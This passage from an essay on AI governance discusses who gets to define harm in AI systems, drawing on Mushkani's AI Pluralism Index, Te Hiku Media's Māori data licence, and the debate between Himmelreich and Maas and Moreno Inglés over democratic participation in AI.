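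Someone also has to decide which objections to reject. Mushkani would exclude, for example, any idea of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a danger. He wants a named authority to make such decisions, give reasons and allow appeals. That is a reasonable limit on pluralism, but the authority would have considerable power over the definition of harm. Mushkani acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the audit improves decisions or that two auditors would reach the same result.

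### Scoring companies on pluralism

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which is meant to measure how far AI developers share power. The index scores developers from 0 to 1 on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, and counts only practices that leave public evidence. A survey gets no credit unless the company publishes what it did with the answers, and a consultation gets full credit only if people from several world regions could take part.

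In the pilot, which used evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32, Anthropic 0.20, and the other producers between 0.12 and 0.17. Each score averages only the indicators for which the index had evidence, about 40% of them for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. The method also allows for counting every unknown as zero or as full marks. If the gaps were spread evenly across the four areas, this would put OpenAI's score between 0.13 (0.32 × 0.40) and 0.73 (0.13 + 0.60), and Anthropic's between 0.06 and 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show which company shares more power, though it suggests that companies publish little about the subject.

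The index also leaves out many community projects because they don't run a continuing service, although some of them may give participants the most control. It mainly measures whether a company responds to the people it consults. An advisory board with a public charter, published minutes and members from several continents could earn full credit even if no affected community had chosen any of its members.

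### Te Hiku Media and ownership

Māori speakers recorded 300 hours of their language in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. The broadcaster began in 1990 after a long struggle for Māori control of broadcasting, and represents five iwi, or tribes, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. It has digitised more than 30 years of recordings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their data, and that Te Hiku trains its models only on material people have agreed to share.

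Te Hiku controls the use of its tools and data through a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Kukutai (2024) writes that the licence for its language software draws on tribal protocols and forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language collections. Dalal and colleagues note that organisations that want the data must also respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to Māori people. The licence in effect defines harm, though it covers harmful uses more than harmful answers. Te Hiku can enforce this definition by refusing access. The definition can also change, because the text of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* describes it as a "living license". Thuy had no power to define harm, to enforce a definition by refusing access, or to change it.

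Te Hiku also had ties to its community long before it built any AI, and most consultations have no such history. But under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of whatever people share through its pronunciation app. A speaker who thinks a particular use is harmless, or that Te Hiku has approved a harmful one, has to persuade Te Hiku. A licence mainly governs outsiders, so how easily she can do this depends on the organisation and its tribes.

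Other Māori bodies speak about data too. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* describes rules from a national group that wants Māori leaders to have a role in governing AI. With several bodies to choose from, a company could go to whichever was easiest to satisfy. Ownership makes it harder for outsiders to take a community's data, but it doesn't rule out elite capture within the community.

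Few groups could copy the arrangement easily, because it grew out of treaty claims that groups such as wheelchair users can't make. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) traces Te Hiku's position to claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. In 1986 the tribunal that hears such claims agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, a treasure. Its recommendations generally aren't binding, and governments acted on them to varying degrees. Money from a later claim over the radio spectrum for 4G phones paid for Te Hiku's research on speech recognition.

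A licence also binds only people who need the owner's data, so a company that can find enough recordings elsewhere doesn't have to ask Te Hiku. Te Hiku has criticised Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech-recognition model, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to an article that calls the model "another case study in Colonisation".

Tang (2026) argues in *Reframing Impact* that a country with its own powerful servers has not democratised power if Silicon Valley or Beijing still controls the model and its values. For a community worried about a chatbot's answers, the right to change the model may matter more than owning the hardware, but that right is the asset the developer is least likely to sell.

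### The case for ordinary government

Vetoes, appeals and licences all need somebody to enforce them, usually the state. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues against broader and deeper public participation in AI. On his account, people can demand democratic control over something that coerces them, pervades their lives or makes them cooperate in a common scheme. He argues that states do all three while AI by itself does none of them, and that when a court or a welfare office uses AI, the power belongs to an institution that existing law already governs.

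Himmelreich concludes that more participation would largely duplicate existing government. He also argues that it would take resources, leading to injustices, and that public attention would miss some moral problems. He doesn't think participation is the right response to discrimination or oppression. He would leave technical details to developers and let democratic institutions set the general rules, while making the agencies that carry out those rules more democratic. An equality regulator with the power to inspect a chatbot might do more for the deaf cleaner than a workshop she has no time to attend.

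Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, agree that participation is expensive, that not everyone should take part in everything, and that much of the debate is superficial. But they reject the claim that AI doesn't coerce. They argue that medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that people in modern societies can't opt out. They also argue that AI's effects can't be separated from society's, since whoever defines a "fair" system influences how it treats particular groups.

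Maas and Moreno Inglés are right that people can't easily opt out of AI, but that alone doesn't show that people should help design it. People can't easily opt out of electricity or banking either, and many countries control these through regulators without involving customers in design. Their better argument is about arbitrary power. The subjects of a kind dictator have no guarantee that the kindness will last. People whom a company invites to define harm are in a similar but milder position, because the company can stop inviting them or use only the suggestions it likes.

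Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth". The EU's AI Act says in its recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, that providers of high-risk systems should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and that those who deploy such systems "could" do so. Maas and Moreno Inglés think this gives companies too much discretion. But they doubt that a law could list the right participants for every system, since even two hospitals in one country may work differently. They propose that the law require each design process to include an independent person or body trained for this work, who would suggest whom to involve and check that developers took participants' views seriously. Developers would have to publish the input they received and what they did with it, and participants could contest the result.

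This would make the developer answer to participants, which few existing consultations do, but it would do less to make participants answer to anyone else. The independent body would suggest the groups, and if it suggested the usual charities, the law would give the charities' staff more power without making those staff more representative.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also recommend looking at other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives and data trusts, with each asset under the most local control possible. Cooperatives can let their members elect the people in charge. But someone insulted in a chatbot's output may be neither a member nor a user, and would then have no vote.

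Elected government does better on this point, because every adult citizen can usually vote, whether or not they have heard of the system. But small groups still have little influence. A politician with 100,000 voters in their constituency can safely ignore a group of 100 unless other people care too. Detroit's elected council, for example, renewed its facial recognition contract despite civil rights groups' objections. Voters in one country also can't remove the government that regulates a company in another.

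In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceived, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich wants agencies to become more democratic, and Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to make participation binding. A regulator could serve both aims by requiring developers to publish their definitions of harm, answer objections from anyone affected, and let an independent auditor check the answers. The deaf cleaner could then object on her own behalf, without first being chosen to represent deaf people. She would still need to learn about the definition, find it in sign language or a language she reads comfortably, and have time to reply.
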